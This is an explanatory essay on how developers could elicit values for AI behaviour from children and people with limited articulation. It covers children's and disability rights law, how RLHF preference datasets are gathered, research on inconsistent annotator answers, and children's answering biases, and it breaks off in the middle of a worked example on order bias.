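# Eliciting values for AI behaviour from children and others who cannot yet state them well

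## Who is asked how AI should behave, and who is left out

Value elicitation is the work of finding out what people value, by asking them, observing them or working with them. Companies that build AI systems need it because a chatbot must respond when a user wants help with a lie, a diet or a quarrel, and engineering alone cannot settle which response is right. A value is something a person holds to be important or right, and it can guide many choices. A preference is narrower, a ranking of one option above another, and only sometimes expresses a value. A user may pick the shorter of two answers because they believe in plain speaking, or because it is late and they are tired.

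People's values reach an AI system mainly in two ways. The first is training on judgements, in which the developer shows people pairs of answers from a model, asks which is better, and trains the model to produce more answers like the ones they picked. These people, known as annotators, are usually adults doing paid work. They never have to say what they value, because the developer infers it from their choices.

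The other way is a written specification, a statement of how the system should behave. Developers publish such documents under names like "constitution" or "model spec". Staff write the text, sometimes after consulting experts or the public, and the developer then trains the model to follow it. This way does require people to state their values in words. Someone with a view on whether a chatbot should keep a child's secret from the child's parents has to argue for it as a general rule, or find someone else who will.

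Choosing between two written passages and filling in a consultation form both suit literate adults who know what they want and can say so. A five-year-old cannot read two paragraphs and choose between them. A woman who lost most of her speech in a stroke may have firm opinions about the assistant on her phone but be unable to enter them in a consultation form. Both have limited articulation, which means difficulty putting one's values into the words or format a procedure asks for, whether or not one has them.

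### Having values and being able to state them

Having values, being able to state them, and being able to state them in the format on offer are three different things. A four-year-old who insists that everyone gets a turn is acting on something like fairness but could not name it. An eleven-year-old may say clearly that a chatbot shouldn't pretend to be a friend, then struggle to give the same opinion on a seven-point scale. To a developer, both children look the same as someone who has no view at all, because all three leave blank or careless answers in the data. But a new format would help the eleven-year-old, while the four-year-old needs somebody to watch and interpret, and no method can elicit a view from someone who has none.

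In *General comment No. 12* (2009), the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child wrote that research shows children form views from the youngest age, even when they cannot express them verbally. It listed play, body language, facial expressions, drawing and painting as ways very young children show understanding, choices and preferences. A preference for the red cup is not yet a value, though, and it is harder to say how early children hold values.

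Limited articulation comes in several kinds, and the differences affect what a developer could do about it.

- Children cannot state their values *yet*. The values are themselves still forming, so even a perfect record of what a child cares about at six may be out of date at nine.
- Non-speaking people, and people with aphasia (a loss of language, often after a stroke), cannot state them *in speech*. Many have settled values and lack only a channel.
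- Some people with intellectual disabilities can answer questions but not *reliably*: the answer may depend on how the question was put, or on who put it.
- People with advanced dementia can *no longer* state them. They once could, so there may be letters, habits and relatives' memories to go on, and these may clash with what the person seems to want now.

The groups overlap, since a child may also be non-speaking. A person's ability to express their views can also change. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child lists information, experience, environment and levels of support among the factors that help a child develop the capacity to form a view. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities makes a similar point about adults in *General comment No. 1* (2014), noting that decision-making skills vary from person to person and that one person's skills vary with their surroundings.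 Someone who fails to answer on a touchscreen in a clinic may manage at home with a familiar helper.

### Why ask them at all

The plainest reason to ask children how AI should behave is that it already affects them. UNICEF, the UN's fund for children, estimated in *Children are adopting AI technologies more than three times faster than adults* (2026) that at least 20 million children in ten countries have used AI. About 13 million use it for learning and homework, and more than 2 million, one in ten, ask it for advice on things that worry them. UNICEF added that children have far less power than adults to avoid or challenge these systems and will live with the results the longest. The estimates come from household surveys of roughly 1,000 internet-using children per country, aged 12 to 17, so they exclude younger children, who have the most trouble stating what they want.

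Children may also know things that adults don't. The Children's Law Centre, in *Young People's Voices* (2026), reported focus groups and surveys with teenagers in Northern Ireland, most of them from its advisory panel of 14-to-17-year-olds. One used AI for questions that parents and teachers could not answer, such as how to find university scholarships. Another saw it as a stopgap where doctors are hard to reach. Several used it while disapproving of it, and one said that friends call AI bad and "end up using it for convenience". A developer who only counted sessions would score these teenagers as satisfied users and miss the conflict between what they choose in the moment and what they value.

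This group is small and unusual. Teenagers who volunteer for a rights panel are among the most articulate under-18s anyone could recruit, one of them had already researched AI, and the centre's staff drafted the final text. Their work shows that some adolescents have something to add, but it is little evidence about six-year-olds. Broader consultations also suggest that young people have something to add, but don't go much deeper. *Children's perspectives on their best interests and AI* (Özkul and Vosloo, 2025) reports that when UNICEF researchers asked children aged 10 to 17 in seven countries about their best interests online, AI came up in every country, although it was not a focus of the study.

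### The legal right to be heard

The third reason is that children have a right to be heard, whether or not their answers turn out to be useful. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child requires states to assure every child "capable of forming his or her own views" the right to express them freely in all matters affecting the child. Those views must be given "due weight in accordance with the age and maturity of the child".

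The article has two parts, a threshold and a weighting, and the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child reads them differently. The Committee sets the threshold very low. States should presume that a child can form views, without requiring the child to prove it, and there is no minimum age. The child needs enough understanding to form a view on the matter, not comprehensive knowledge of it. Children with disabilities should have whatever mode of communication they need. "Freely" means without pressure or manipulation, and that the view must be the child's own.

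Deciding how much weight to give a child's views is more demanding. The committee says age alone cannot settle it, because children of the same age can differ in understanding, so adults must judge maturity case by case. It describes maturity as the ability to understand and assess the implications of a matter, and also as the capacity to express views "in a reasonable and independent manner". The second description fits poorly with the low threshold for being heard. If maturity is partly a matter of expression, a child who struggles to put views into words can pass the threshold through drawing or play, then have those views given less weight because of the same difficulty. Case-by-case judgement is also hard to picture for a model that millions of children use. The committee concedes that maturity is harder to assess when children speak as a group, but it still wants states to make every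 effort to hear them collectively.

Under a related principle, evolving capacities, a child's say grows with the child's understanding. Parents have a right and duty to guide, but the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child writes that as the child learns more, guidance should turn into reminders and advice, and later into an exchange on an equal footing. The committee names no age for the change. Its *General comment No. 25* (2021), which applies the convention to digital technology, adds that competence develops unevenly across areas of skill. A twelve-year-old might be able to tell whether a chatbot's tone is patronising but have a poor grasp of what happens to the chat logs.

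The 2021 comment also comes closest to addressing who shapes AI. It counts AI as part of the digital environment and asks states to ensure that digital service providers "actively engage with children", with safeguards, and give their views due consideration when developing products. The *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025), which ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, signed with UNICEF, UNESCO and other bodies, is more specific. It calls for a diverse group of children to help design, develop, deploy and review AI models. Neither document binds companies directly. The convention places its duties on states, and the general comments are the committee's guidance on how to meet them.

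Article 12 of the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* gives adults with disabilities legal capacity, the power to hold rights and act on them, on an equal basis with others. States must provide the support a person needs to use it, and safeguards must respect the person's "rights, will and preferences". The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities concludes that weak decision-making skills never justify removing legal capacity, and that states should replace guardianship with supported decision-making, in which the person decides with help. If nobody can establish what an adult wants even after significant efforts, the committee says the decision should follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" rather than the adult's best interests.

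Governments have taken widely different approaches to Article 12. Paul Skowron of York Law School points out that the committee gave little guidance on what the new standard, a "best interpretation", is, and argues that nobody should treat "best" as a synonym for "true". The same caution applies to reading values from the gestures of a man with advanced dementia, where several readings may be defensible. Strictly, though, Article 12 concerns a person's own legal decisions, not a company's rules for a chatbot. Article 4(3) is more directly relevant. It requires states to consult closely with people with disabilities, including children, through their representative organisations when making laws and policies that concern them. That would cover an AI statute more clearly than a model spec.

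The standard under the two treaties changes at adulthood. For a non-speaking girl of twelve, her best interests are a primary consideration and her views carry weight according to her age and maturity. Once she is an adult, the disability committee rules out using her best interests as the standard.

### Reasons for caution

The case against relying on what children say starts from those best interests. Adults overrule children about bedtime and medicine, and few people object. A lonely thirteen-year-old may sincerely want a companion chatbot that is always available and never disagrees. A developer cannot fully satisfy that wish and also follow the ITU statement, which calls for built-in safeguards against unhealthy emotional attachment in any AI that mimics human interaction.

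The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child denies any tension between a child's best interests and the right to be heard, because best interests set the objective and hearing the child is the method for reaching it. This seems too simple, since a child can be heard carefully and still want something that is bad for them. But the committee is right that the convention gives children a hearing and not a veto, and that adults who decide what is good for children without asking them are partly guessing. How much the guess matters depends on the question. UNICEF research found that people had used AI tools to turn the likenesses of at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries into sexual images within a year, and developers don't need to consult children before blocking that. Adults have much less to go on without children's views when they decide whether a homework tutor should give the answer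 or hold it back.

A second worry is that taking part can burden children, since testing whether a model gives harmful answers involves reading harmful answers. The committee warns that a hearing can be traumatic, that nobody should interview a child more often than necessary, and that expressing a view is a choice, not an obligation. Children should therefore give assent, which is their own agreement to take part, alongside a guardian's legal consent. Assent needs roughly what the committee requires for participation. Children should know what the exercise is for and what it might change, nobody may coerce them, and they must know that they can stop at any stage. If body language counts as expressing a view, it should also count as refusing, so a toddler who pushes the tablet away has withdrawn. The principle of evolving capacities applies here too, so a sixteen-year-old's assent should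 be close to decisive.

Consultation can also shift responsibility onto people who have no power over the product. A company that has run a workshop with forty schoolchildren can cite it when something goes wrong, although the children had no control over the training, the budget or the release date. The committee condemns tokenism, meaning exercises that let children speak but give their views no weight, and requires organisers to tell children afterwards how they used what the children said. This feedback makes a token exercise easier to spot, but responsibility for the product must remain with the developer.

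These objections are relevant to what to ask children, how often to ask them, and who is responsible for the result. They are weaker reasons for not asking at all, because developers will decide how AI behaves anyway, and those decisions will include someone's idea of what children value.

### The demand in 2026

Pressure to ask children about AI has grown. On 22 September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told a meeting in New York that today's children are the first generation to grow up with AI, "yet often the last to be asked for their views" (Global Issues, *‘Ask us first’*, 2026). His office and its partners had surveyed more than 1,000 children in 49 countries. The children worried about fake images of real people, the harvesting of personal data, the loss of creativity, and AI crowding out relationships with family, friends, teachers or therapists. They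 wanted to be heard before decisions are made. Türk called for independent oversight and for human rights risk assessments before products reach the market, and said that voluntary commitments are not enough.

The meeting built on a coalition for children's rights in the age of AI, which launched in July at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. UN News (2026) lists UNICEF, UNESCO and the UN human rights office among its founding members, and seventeen countries had joined by September. A joint civil-society statement published in July by the 5Rights Foundation (2026) similarly complains that children are among the earliest users of new technologies but remain largely absent from AI governance. The current reference text for companies and governments is the third version of UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children*, from 2025, prepared with an expert advisory group and a twelve-country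 study of children and caregivers. Most of its ten requirements concern what adults owe children, such as safety, privacy and fairness, but one is inclusion "of and for children".

Practice lags behind. The draft AI strategy that the Northern Irish teenagers were commenting on in November 2026 did not mention children, and the Children's Law Centre said it had been drafted without drawing on children's views. Companies seem unsure how to start involving children. UNICEF's *From principles to practice* (2026) summarises a July workshop with 27 experts, including representatives of 14 businesses. They accepted that children's voices matter in AI design, but could not agree with confidence on whether children should take part in testing at all, when to consult them, or whether caregivers or synthetic data could take their place.

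## How preference data is collected now, and what it demands of people

Children are difficult to involve partly because developers designed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training on people's judgements, for adult annotators. The annotators compare two or more answers to each prompt. The developer then fits a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices, and trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

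Researchers often say little about the people who provide preference data. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 much-cited papers on aligning AI with human values and found that only 29 reported how many people had judged the answers. Two open datasets have much fuller records, which are a good guide to what an annotator has to be able to do.

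### Who can become an annotator

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger dataset from Meta called Community Alignment. A data-labelling company hired its 3,603 annotators at $28 to $90 an hour, and they made 233,319 comparisons in spring and autumn 2025.

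| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Where annotators came from | Born in 75 countries | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Age | Over 18 only, confirmed before the survey | Youngest reported band is 18 to 34 |
| Language | English | English, French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi, plus some English for everyone |
| Task | Score up to four answers on a slider | Choose the best of four answers |
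| Under-18s | None | None reported |
| Data on disability | None reported | None reported |

Community Alignment's age bands don't cover every annotator. In France, about 12% fall outside them, presumably because they gave no age. To improve representation, Zhang and colleagues aimed the second wave at groups the first had missed, and published subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. But these subsets include only people aged 18 and over, and they couldn't be balanced on disability because it wasn't recorded.

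The procedure was hard for some adults too. Annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by live video call, and the instructions warned everyone that the page had two scrollbars. Someone who operates a computer with a single switch or by eye movement would need a different page. Even people rating answers in Hindi or Italian needed some English, because the instructions and the written explanations that staff audited were in English. Only 8% of the American annotators had no more than a secondary education.

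### Instructions, prompts and answers

Zhang and colleagues told annotators for Community Alignment to rely only on their own opinion, ignore what the company or other people might value, and read each answer carefully. When annotators wrote their own prompts, the researchers reused wording from PRISM and asked them to talk to the model about "something important to you or that represents your values", giving work, religion, family, relationships, politics and culture as examples.

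To follow these instructions, annotators have to know what matters to them, separate it from what others expect of them, and turn it into a typed question. An articulate eleven-year-old could probably do this if school, friends and games were added to the list of examples. A six-year-old would need help with the typing and might not be able to separate their own opinion from the one the adult seems to want.

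Annotators also judged answers to 1,146 ready-made prompts, which a language model wrote and professionals translated into the other languages. Zhang and colleagues told the model to avoid mental, emotional and physical health, online and offline safety, and politics. That is understandable for paid work, but many children ask AI about things that worry them. Community Alignment covers such worries only where an adult raised them.

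PRISM participants also had to read and compare up to four answers, each about 50 words long, before scoring them on a slider. Community Alignment annotators read and compared answers two to four times per conversation. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that scoring on a scale demands more thought than ranking. They chose it because scores show how strongly someone prefers an answer, and because a researcher can turn scores into rankings but not the reverse. Choosing between two answers would be easier for a child or an adult with an intellectual disability, but it would not show how strongly they preferred one.

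A choice also depends on the options offered. Zhang and colleagues compare choosing from a limited set of answers to choosing between an apple and a banana when you want a mamey, a tropical fruit. They surveyed 15,000 adults in five countries and found wide differences in the values people wanted answers to reflect, while the answers 21 language models gave in English reflected only a narrow range of values. With ordinary sampling, a set of four answers included one that reflected traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking a single model to write four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%, and models trained on the more varied sets learned people's preferences much better. Likewise, if a seven-year-old could follow none of the four answers, recruiting seven-year-olds would reveal very little about how they want a model to talk to them.

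Finally, annotators have to show that they are paying attention. Everyone on Community Alignment began with ten practice tasks, about 9% of which were tests with only one relevant answer. In one example, the prompt asked for a school science essay, and the wrong answers were about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. Annotators who failed two of these tests had to leave. Auditors also graded annotators' written reasons for their choices, and removed people whose reasons were repeatedly poor. In all, more than 350 people lost their place after failing several checks.

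Some check like this is necessary, since people paid by the task or the hour have an incentive to rush. But requiring written reasons also tests writing ability. A man with aphasia could read four answers, choose the one he prefers, and fail the audit because he can't explain his choice in written English.

### From choices to a trained model

The reward model gives every answer a number, its score. To connect scores with choices, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons:

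P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

P(A over B) is the predicted chance that an annotator picks answer A over answer B. The scores of the two answers are r_A and r_B, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The chance depends only on the gap between the scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A scores 1 more than B, exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the chance is 1/1.37, or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives about 88%.

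To fit the reward model, the developer works backwards from the annotators' choices, searching for the scores that make those choices most likely. If 73 out of 100 annotators picked A, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is about 1. The reward model is a neural network that takes in the prompt and the answer, so after training on many comparisons it can score answers that no person has judged. In the last stage, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model but still learn from the same kind of comparison.

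Very different groups of 100 people can produce the same 73 votes for A. All 100 might lean mildly towards A, or 73 might firmly want A and 27 firmly want B. Or 46 might firmly want A while the other 54 have no view and guess, with half of them picking A. The formula returns a gap of 1 each time, although in the second case 27 people lose out and in the third nobody wants B. If the 54 undecided people all picked the longer answer instead, and that happened to be B, B would win by 54 to 46. So the procedure needs annotators to have a view, but the recorded choice doesn't show whether they did.

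Even a real preference may be weak evidence of a person's values. Smart and colleagues found that 82% of the papers in their review used preferences as a stand-in for values, and that 79% never defined or described values. Their sample ends in 2024, and pairs of readers disagreed about a quarter of the time on whether a paper defined the term. PRISM provides some evidence against this substitution. Participants first rated how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy and creativity, and later rated how much each quality had influenced their choice of answer. The two sets of ratings were only weakly related, though Kirk and colleagues suspect that the design of the task explains some of the difference.

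Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) argue in *Co-Constructing Alignment* that values are largely tacit and hard for anyone to put into words, so interactive AI systems rely on preferences instead. They used diaries, pictures and mock interface parts, as well as discussion, to elicit values from 12 academic researchers. If academics need these aids to state their values, the difficulty extends beyond the groups in which it is most obvious.

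### Answers without an opinion behind them

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, questions whether the recorded choices are preferences at all. It starts with survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave answers that looked close to random. Later work suggested that people with no opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Psychologists have also found that people may choose one option over another and then rate the rejected one higher, and that they make different decisions when a 10% death rate is described as a 90% survival rate. In such cases people seem to work out a preference while answering.

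Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four kinds, each with its own remedy.

- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. One PRISM participant scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The developer should discard such answers or give them less weight.
- A *constructed preference* forms while the person is answering, and so depends on how the question is put. A participant scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the next. These answers carry some information, but the developer should improve the question.
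- A *measurement artefact* comes from a fault in the task or a lapse in attention. When a model simply repeated the user's words back, one person gave it 1 and also 47. The remedy is to repair the task or screen the annotators.
- A *genuine preference* reflects a real attitude, even if the attitude is still unsettled. Someone scored a model's agreement with a remark about insurrection at 63 and 85. This is what the developer should train on.

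They propose four consistency tests to tell these apart. The developer can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, reverse the order of the answers, or ask about the same value through a different item. On a 100-point scale, a person counts as consistent if their ratings of a repeated item are within about 15 points of each other. Failing on repeats suggests a non-attitude, and failing on rewording suggests a constructed preference. None of the tests detects when people understand a word differently but stick to their meaning. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both will look consistent.

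### What the tests found

Most preference datasets contain no repeated items, so Ghafouri and colleagues used two that happened to have near-duplicates. In PRISM they found 683 pairs where one person had scored very similar material, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores differed by 15 points or more. They then kept only the 44 cases where the prompt, answer and model were identical, and in these the average difference was 35 points. They classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

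These 44 cases show that some adults contradict themselves badly, but they are weak evidence of how often adults do so when values are at stake. Only four of the 44 involved value-laden content. The researchers picked cases that were already inconsistent, so the percentages describe only inconsistent cases. They also classified each case by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it, so it is unsurprising that they labelled every greeting a non-attitude. PRISM participants often scored several answers side by side on a slider without visible numbers, so a score of 10 for a greeting might partly mean that the participant preferred the other greetings on the screen.

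The paper also reports that the median PRISM participant gave conflicting scores to 56% of similar pairs. This figure looks doubtful. It is far above the 20% for the dataset as a whole. A robustness check in the appendix counts 43,933 similar pairs, with a 55% conflict rate, at the same similarity threshold that gave 683 pairs in the main analysis. PRISM has 8,011 conversations, and pairing the four opening answers in each would give at most about 48,000 pairs. If the larger count consists mainly of different answers to the same prompt, many of the "conflicts" are just people preferring one answer to another, as they were asked to do.

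The second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), gives a cleaner test. In it, 100 people from Prolific each rated how harmful the same 150 prompts were, from 0 (asking about the weather) to 100 (asking how to traffic children). Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three of the pairs to be equivalent in meaning. On those three, 71% of people's paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart. In the other four pairs, one prompt should have seemed more harmful, but people clearly rated the less harmful one higher in 8% of cases.

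Wording had the largest effect when the subject was technical. Two prompts asked how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, one by overriding "boron control systems" and the other by manipulating "boron levels". One annotator rated the first 100 and the second 0. The average also fell, from about 80 to 65, so adding more annotators would not have removed the difference. On a pair of harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart. There were only seven pairs, and a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, but this is still fairly good evidence that wording affects how many adults rate questions they know little about.

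### How much inconsistency changes the result

The paper's best-known claim is that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. If this is right, a model's safety training would depend on which annotators happened to have a settled view. The appendix, however, supports a smaller effect.

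For this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme and divided that by the variation in random samples of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference to how the person rated. They then split the annotators at the median ratio, repeatedly drew panels of five, and took each panel's majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50.

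Compared with panels drawn from the whole group, panels of consistent annotators reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%, and panels of inconsistent annotators reversed it on 11 prompts. The reported figure of about 18.6% adds the two together, for 28 prompts. The 13-point gap is between the consistent half and the inconsistent half, so dropping the inconsistent half would raise the overall average by about half that, between 6 and 7 points. PluriHarms also consists mostly of borderline prompts by design, so its majorities are easier to overturn than those in an ordinary dataset.

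An effect of 11% would still be worth knowing about, but the ratio may not measure the relevant kind of consistency. Someone who gives 90 to every prompt about self-harm, whether it asks for a method or for ways to keep a friend safe, gets a low ratio and counts as consistent, while someone who carefully tells those prompts apart gets a higher ratio. This might partly explain why the "consistent" annotators were also the stricter ones. The repeated and reworded items don't have this problem and are better evidence.

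Ghafouri and colleagues respond to several objections, including that better statistics could account for the noise, for example by adding a reliability term for each annotator to the Bradley–Terry model. They reply that a person with no opinion and a person swayed by wording need different remedies, and that the errors lean towards leniency instead of cancelling out. The first point seems right, but the second is less secure because it relies on the ratio.

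The researchers argue that carelessness alone does not explain the inconsistency, because it persists among annotators who pass attention checks and varies with the content. Age, education, income and politics explained almost none of it, so a developer could not solve the problem by screening out one group of adults. They estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 budget, but concede that nobody yet knows whether using the repeated items to filter or reweight answers produces a better reward model.

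Human ratings may matter less as developers turn to AI judges, a trend that Smart and colleagues describe as "alignment without humans". But developers validate AI judges by comparing them with human ratings. If the raters are all adults and some of them guessed, the AI judge will tend to reproduce both problems at a larger scale.

### What this means for including children

Developers routinely train on answers from adults who had no opinion or formed one on the spot, usually without checking. This weakens an obvious reason for leaving children out of preference data, which is that they don't yet have settled views. On this point adults and children differ partly in degree, and the difference probably depends on the question. A ten-year-old who uses a homework tutor every day may have a firmer view on whether it should give away the answer than an adult crowdworker has on boron levels in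 a reactor. This favours testing the answers over excluding people by age.

This does not mean that children's answers are as good as adults'. None of these datasets is known to include children, and none of the studies compares the two groups. Children may contradict themselves far more often, and they have their own response biases, such as agreeing with whatever an adult suggests. Most of the adults also did reasonably well. In PluriHarms their ratings followed the themes more closely than chance would predict, and on equivalent prompts about seven in ten were consistent. A child with a settled view would still need to read the answers, use the software and get past the age check.

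The consistency tests would also need changes for these groups. To judge an individual annotator, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 repeated items, making up 5 to 8% of the total. That implies about 190 items or more per person, and few nine-year-olds would finish that many. The median Community Alignment annotator made only 67 comparisons. A smaller set with a higher share of repeats would be more realistic, though it would give a rougher estimate of consistency.

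The results would be harder to interpret as well. A child who always picks the answer on the left will pass a test that repeats items in the same order and fail one that reverses them. A non-speaking woman who hits the wrong symbol has a problem with the device, so it would be a mistake to discard her answers as non-attitudes. A child who gives one answer in June and another in December may have had no view, or may have changed their mind for good reasons. Repeating the question within the same week as well as months later would help separate those cases.

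## How far answers to direct questions can be trusted

The consistency tests for adult annotators can flag an unreliable answer but can't show why it is unreliable. The reason matters with children, because the same bad answer can come from several failures, each with its own remedy. Survey researchers divide answering into steps, and *Five Degrees of Happiness* (Hall, Hume and Tazzyman, 2016) applies this idea to children. Roughly, a child has to understand the question, recall something relevant or form a view on the spot, fit that view to the options, and decide what to tell the adult who asked.

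Suppose a researcher asks a six-year-old, "Should the homework helper tell your teacher when you get stuck?" She may not realise that "helper" means the program on the tablet. She may never have thought about the question. She may want it to tell the teacher about maths but not spelling, and have only "yes" and "no" to choose from. Or she may have a clear view but say the opposite because the researcher looks like a teacher. The researcher could record the same answer in each case.

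### Saying yes whatever the question

Acquiescence, the tendency to say yes or agree whatever is asked, is strongest in the youngest children. In *Do young children always say yes to yes-no questions?*, Fritzley and Lee (2003) ran four experiments in which they asked children aged two to five comprehensible and incomprehensible questions about familiar and unfamiliar objects. Two-year-olds leaned consistently towards yes, and results for three-year-olds were mixed. Four- and five-year-olds showed no bias on questions they could understand but leaned towards no on the incomprehensible ones.

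A five-year-old's "no" to "Should the app disclose its provenance?" may only mean that the child did not understand the question. Children outgrow a bias towards answering yes at different ages. Among 108 Vietnamese and Japanese children aged two to five, the four-year-olds still showed this bias when asked about familiar things.

Yes-bias can distort even what children report about their own actions. In *Peeking and lying in the temptation resistance paradigm in 2.5-year-olds*, researchers told toddlers not to peek and later asked whether they had. Of those who had not peeked, 40% said they had. The researchers suggest that children this young tend to agree with adults, and may hear "did you" as a question about whether they remember the rule. If toddlers wrongly say "yes" about their own actions, their "yes" to a question about what a chatbot should do is very weak evidence of what they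 think.

Since the 1980s, many psychologists have also regarded acquiescence as a trait of people with intellectual disabilities. An overview of survey methods, *A person-centered approach to home and community-based services outcome measurement*, cites evidence that some of them choose the agreeable answer, or the last option, whatever they really think. Biased answers are more likely when questions are harder. Negatively worded questions cause trouble, as do questions about time, frequency or abstract ideas, such as how "inclusive" someone feels in the community.

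Adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities vary widely in how well they can answer direct questions. In an American survey of disability services in 2008–09, interviewers questioned 11,391 of these adults and did not let anyone answer for them. About 62% answered and, in the interviewers' judgement, understood the questions and responded consistently. Most people answered either nearly everything or almost nothing. Those who did well were more likely to have milder disabilities and to communicate mainly by speech, so some of the failures may be due more to the spoken format than to the person's abilities.

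Mark Rapley and Charles Antaki, who analysed such interviews, dispute that acquiescence is a trait at all. *Questioning the answer*, a study of conversations with young people with intellectual disabilities, summarises their argument that test results may depend as much on how the interviewer asks as on who is answering. *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow‐Up Questions* shows one way this can happen. Preschoolers guessed which of two cups hid a sticker, and the experimenter then asked a neutral follow-up question. The children tended to switch their guess if the experimenter knew where the sticker was.

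A child who is asked the same question twice may reasonably infer that the first answer was wrong, since an adult who knows the answer has little other reason to ask again. An interviewer who repeats a question to check that someone has understood it may therefore change the answer. Questions about values have an advantage here, because the interviewer can honestly say that they don't know what the person thinks.

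### What children can form a view about

Some questions require a kind of reflection that young children can't yet do. The OECD's *Why and how to measure children's subjective well-being* (2026) reviews what surveys can measure at different ages. It is about how children feel about their lives, not their values, but some of its questions, especially those about meaning and choice, require similar reflection.

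| Age | What children can usually answer |
|---|---|
| Under 10 | How they feel now or felt very recently. With careful wording, some questions about satisfaction from about age 8 |
| About 10 to 12 | How satisfied they are with life, preferably through several short questions. Recent feelings. Whether they have "enough choice" in how they spend their time |
| 12 and over | Whether the things they do in life feel worthwhile |
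| 15 and over | A single question about life satisfaction, scored from 0 to 10. Whether they can do what they "really want and value in life" |

By this guide, a researcher could ask an eight-year-old how it felt when the tutor refused to give the answer, if the question came soon afterwards. Asking the same child whether AI should respect people's autonomy probably wouldn't produce a useful answer. These ages are rough, and the OECD says that evidence on single questions is especially thin for 10-to-12-year-olds. It also notes that children with disabilities and those outside mainstream schools are hard to reach in many surveys, so the ages may not apply to them.

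Even teenagers' answers about their own lives seem to depend on where they are asked. Róbert and Szczuka (2025), in *Satisfaction of Adolescents Aged 12–14*, compared 917 Hungarian adolescents who answered at school with 505 who answered at home. Those at school reported less satisfaction with their school and classmates, and those at home reported less satisfaction with their home, family relationships and possessions. The researchers had expected the opposite, that each group would be polite about the place they were in. After adjusting for differences between the groups, adolescents who answered at school had about 2.9 times the odds of giving home a higher rating, and about 70% lower odds of giving school a higher rating, compared with those who answered at home.

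The researchers think that being in a place brings its problems to mind. This is plausible, but other differences between the surveys could also explain the result. Pupils filled in the school survey themselves in 2019, while an interviewer asked the questions in the 2017 home survey. Participants were also selected differently. Ratings of friends and health hardly differed between the two surveys, which suggests that the setting matters most for topics tied to a place. A company that asked about a homework tutor only in classrooms could therefore get different answers than if it asked at home.

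### Choosing the last option

Offering two options instead of yes or no avoids acquiescence but can introduce a bias towards the second option. In *Cake or broccoli?*, Sumner, DeAngelis and colleagues (2019) asked 24 children aged about two to make choices for a bear pictured on a sticker, such as whether it should take a lunchbox or a backpack to school. Each child heard 20 questions and later the same 20 with the options reversed. When the children answered aloud, they chose the second option 85.2% of the time.

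If a child didn't answer, the researcher held up pictures of both options and asked again. Children who then pointed chose the second option only 51.6% of the time, which is close to chance. This is probably because a child who can see both options doesn't have to remember the first one. The difference from spoken answers is large, though the comparison is imperfect because children pointed only after failing to answer aloud, and by then they may have been shyer or more interested in the pictures.

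Sumner and colleagues found the same bias among two-year-olds in recordings of everyday conversations with parents, but not among three- and four-year-olds. However, when they asked 24 three- and four-year-olds to choose between invented names for toys, such as "Stog" and "Meeb", the bias appeared, and it grew stronger as the names got longer. This also suggests that memory plays a part, although children's scores on a separate memory task did not predict how often they chose the second name. Adults, by contrast, tend to pick the first of two options. The bias therefore depends on both age and how hard the options are to remember, and two paragraphs from a chatbot are much harder to remember than two toy names.

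A worked example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose 100 children choose between answers A and B, and 60 of them prefer A. Suppose also that 30% of the children pick whichever answer comes last, regardless of what they prefer, and that B always comes last. Then only 70% of A's supporters choose it:

0.7 × 60 = 42

B gets the other 58 votes, 28 from children who prefer it and 30 from children following the order, so the majority has switched to B. A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula would learn that B is the better answer.

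If the researcher randomises the order so that each answer comes last half the time, the 30 votes that depend on order split evenly, and A gets 42 + 15 = 57. A regains its majority, though the result still doesn't show its exact share.

The researcher can go further by comparing the two orders. A gets 72% of the votes when it comes last and 42% when it comes first. The difference, 30 percentage points, is the share of children who are following the order. Call this share b. Then:

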